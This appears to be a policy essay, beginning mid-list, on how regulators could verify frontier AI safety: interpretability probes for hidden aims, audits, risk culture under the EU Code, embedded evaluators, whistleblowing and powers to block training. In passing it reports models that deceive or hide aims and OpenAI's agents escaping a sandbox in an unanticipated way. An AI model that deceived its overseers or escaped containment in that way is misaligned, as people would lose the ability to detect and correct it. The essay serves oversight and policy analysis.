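- Activation patching, in which researchers alter part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the feature in question.

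An independent verifier would repeat the company's work, using secure hardware that keeps the model secret, and would publish the result even if the work failed to reproduce. Minimum standards would be set outside the contract between the company and the verifier, so the two could not agree to lower them.

The central logic is sound, but it applies fully only to a model that hides perfectly. A model that deceives clumsily will sometimes give itself away, and investigators did find traces left by OpenAI's agents. Clean test results are therefore some evidence of safety, but that evidence is weakest for the most capable models, which are the law's main focus.

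The legal half of the argument is weaker. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and SB 53 mainly requires them to explain how they do so. Neither law requires proof that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and policies to show a mismatch between what governments presume and what evaluators can verify, but they checked only four against the original text. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of the earlier Californian bill, but it kept a smaller penalty. Their paper is more convincing as a warning to officials who might read too much into a company's test results.

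Their remedy can also produce many false alarms. One experiment they cite found that probes could catch at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a model deceived its user in one answer out of 1,000, then among a million answers such a probe would correctly flag about 950 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Investigators could still use the alarms to decide where to look, but a regulator could hardly punish a company because of a single alarm.

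Critics say that research into models' inner workings is too immature for regulators to use, and Seth and Sankarapu respond by proposing a voluntary pilot instead of a legal duty. They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be as fragile as behavioural tests, because a probe can give reproducible results without detecting what makes the model safe. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this less likely but does not rule it out. They also admit that the full method is not yet practical for the largest models. They think that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to substantiate less ambitious claims.

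Other critics prefer "control", or limiting what a model can do so that it causes little harm even if it is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control doesn't establish whether the model has a hidden aim. They are right, but a regulator dealing with skeptics is often better off asking how much harm the model could do, since even LeCun complained about leaky sandboxes. However, a sufficiently capable model may find a way out that nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's agents did.

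### Can a law require a healthy risk culture?

Because documents and tests leave much to the company's judgment, the Code is also meant to influence the people who exercise it. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

The Code's measure on healthy culture is the closest it comes to requiring belief in the risk, but it does not require anyone to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. A chief executive could dismiss the danger and still satisfy the measure by letting staff disagree. The Code lists seven examples of a healthy culture. Leaders explain the framework to staff and allow people to challenge decisions. Risk assessors have enough independence, and incentives that discourage recklessness. Anonymous surveys find that employees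 feel able to raise concerns, and the company acts on their reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true.

An official can check some of these seven examples much more easily than others. A company leaves evidence when it dismisses an engineer who contacted the AI Office or fails to answer an internal complaint, but a chief executive's speech about safety proves almost nothing. Because the seven are only examples, a company could also argue that it promotes a healthy culture in some other way.

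The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets this part of the Code. It sets priorities for both the culture measure and Measure 8.1, which deals with who is responsible for what, but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1 because the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification there. That is a sensible place to start, since an inspector can compare a checklist with an organisation chart.

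Measure 8.1 may also do more to change a skeptical company. A company can satisfy it by having a board committee oversee the risks and by assigning an executive to monitor them who does not also run research or product development. The company would then employ a senior person whose job was to take the danger seriously, whatever the chief executive thought, though it could still appoint someone who shared the chief executive's doubts.

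Financial regulators have tried to improve risk culture for years. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has argued that a culture which discourages unrestrained profit-seeking helps a firm notice and deal with new risks in time. But participants in a review by Starling Insights, a company that publishes on the supervision of culture, said that the focus on "tone from the top" had had limited success, and described a tendency towards superficial fixes. Bank managers see losses regularly enough to remember what the rules are for, but an AI developer may go for years without seeing the accident that its risk culture is supposed to prevent.

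Measure 8.3 will probably achieve most by protecting employees who are already worried. SaferAI's scores for encouraging staff to speak up suggest that many companies had room to improve. Anthropic and G42 got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI got 75%, but most of the others got 10% or less.

### Independent audits

Audits do not depend on the company's own view of its work. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state had passed such a requirement. Nobody will be able to judge the results for more than a year.

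The value of an audit will depend largely on whether auditors check that a company followed its own procedures, that its safeguards work, or that it identified the right risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework required almost nothing.

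Audits also need a serious penalty. In the worked example, the invented firm faced a €1 billion fine, so an audit that exposed superficial work only one time in ten would have made real work cheaper. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation in California, superficial work would be cheaper even if the audit were certain to expose it. The firm would pay about $3 million for its documents and the fine together, compared with $50 million for the real work.

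A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the AI Office is developing to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. That will be difficult when developers are their main customers, unless a public body or an industry-wide levy funds the evaluations.

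### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An outside evaluator usually sees the model that a company decides to show, for as long as the company allows. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, with much the same access to models, systems, staff and documents as an employee. They could notice that a team had stopped a test early or left out a bad result. They could also examine models that the company uses only internally, which the rules in Europe and China may not cover.

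The AI Office plans an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, leaves open whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, what they may publish, and when a company may redact or delay their findings. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take certain jobs, presumably to keep them from becoming too friendly with the company. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside the laboratories.

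Developers reasonably object that every additional person with access to a model's weights adds a risk of leaks, and that an evaluator who moves between companies could carry secrets to a competitor. Governments can reduce these risks with security checks and confidentiality rules, but cannot remove them.

Regulators also need expertise, and the experience of American meat inspectors showed that constant presence doesn't replace it. The AI Office would need many more specialists to do better than those inspectors did. In July 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. A year later the unit had at most about 40.

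A voluntary scheme would also attract mostly companies that already take the risk seriously. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, although Martino Lena notes that only days earlier it had released a model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. A developer who considers the danger imaginary is unlikely to invite inspectors in, so the law has to require it to give them access.

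### Employees who report problems

Whistleblowers can reveal what no document contains, such as a skipped test. The same drafting chairs found existing protections inadequate and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. The Office has since opened a channel. It costs little and works even if the company's leaders don't believe in the risk at all, as long as someone on the staff does.

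That condition is harder to meet at a skeptical company. An employee can report that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring software, but not a hidden aim in a model if the company never looked for one. Whistleblowing therefore works best alongside a rule that requires the company to search for hidden aims, because the staff who do the search will know whether it was serious.

### The power to block training

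The strongest of these remedies would let a government block risky training before it produces a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would grant this power and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

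David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere have made similar complaints about the large American laboratories. The worry is serious because Anthropic already does much of what the law would require, so compliance would be cheaper for it than for a newcomer. If officials borrowed their tests from the leading companies, a rival might also fail merely for taking a different approach to safety.

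But the power to block training would first affect the companies building the most capable models, including Anthropic. The US government has already forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so the company knows how such powers can hurt it. Legislators can also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting smaller developers, barring companies from choosing their own evaluators, and accepting any method that achieves the same result. Those protections would be worth having even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfless.

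A harder objection is that officials would have to judge a model before anyone could test it. They might block harmless research, or a president might use the power against a company he disliked. Clear criteria and a quick appeal to a court would help with political abuse, but they would not make it easier to judge an untested model.

The outcome would then depend heavily on who had to prove what. If the developer had to show that the chance of a hidden aim was below 1%, it could not train the model with a 10% chance, because good tests could lower that only to about 2%. If the government had to show that the chance was above 50%, it could not stop the training, even if nobody had run any tests. The EU's present rules are closer to the second arrangement, since the Commission must find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order better safeguards against a systemic risk. This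 favors a developer who doubts the danger and has looked for very little evidence of it. A legislature could instead make training conditional on things that officials can verify and a skeptic can provide without changing their mind, such as a secure sandbox, working monitoring software and an embedded evaluator with full access.
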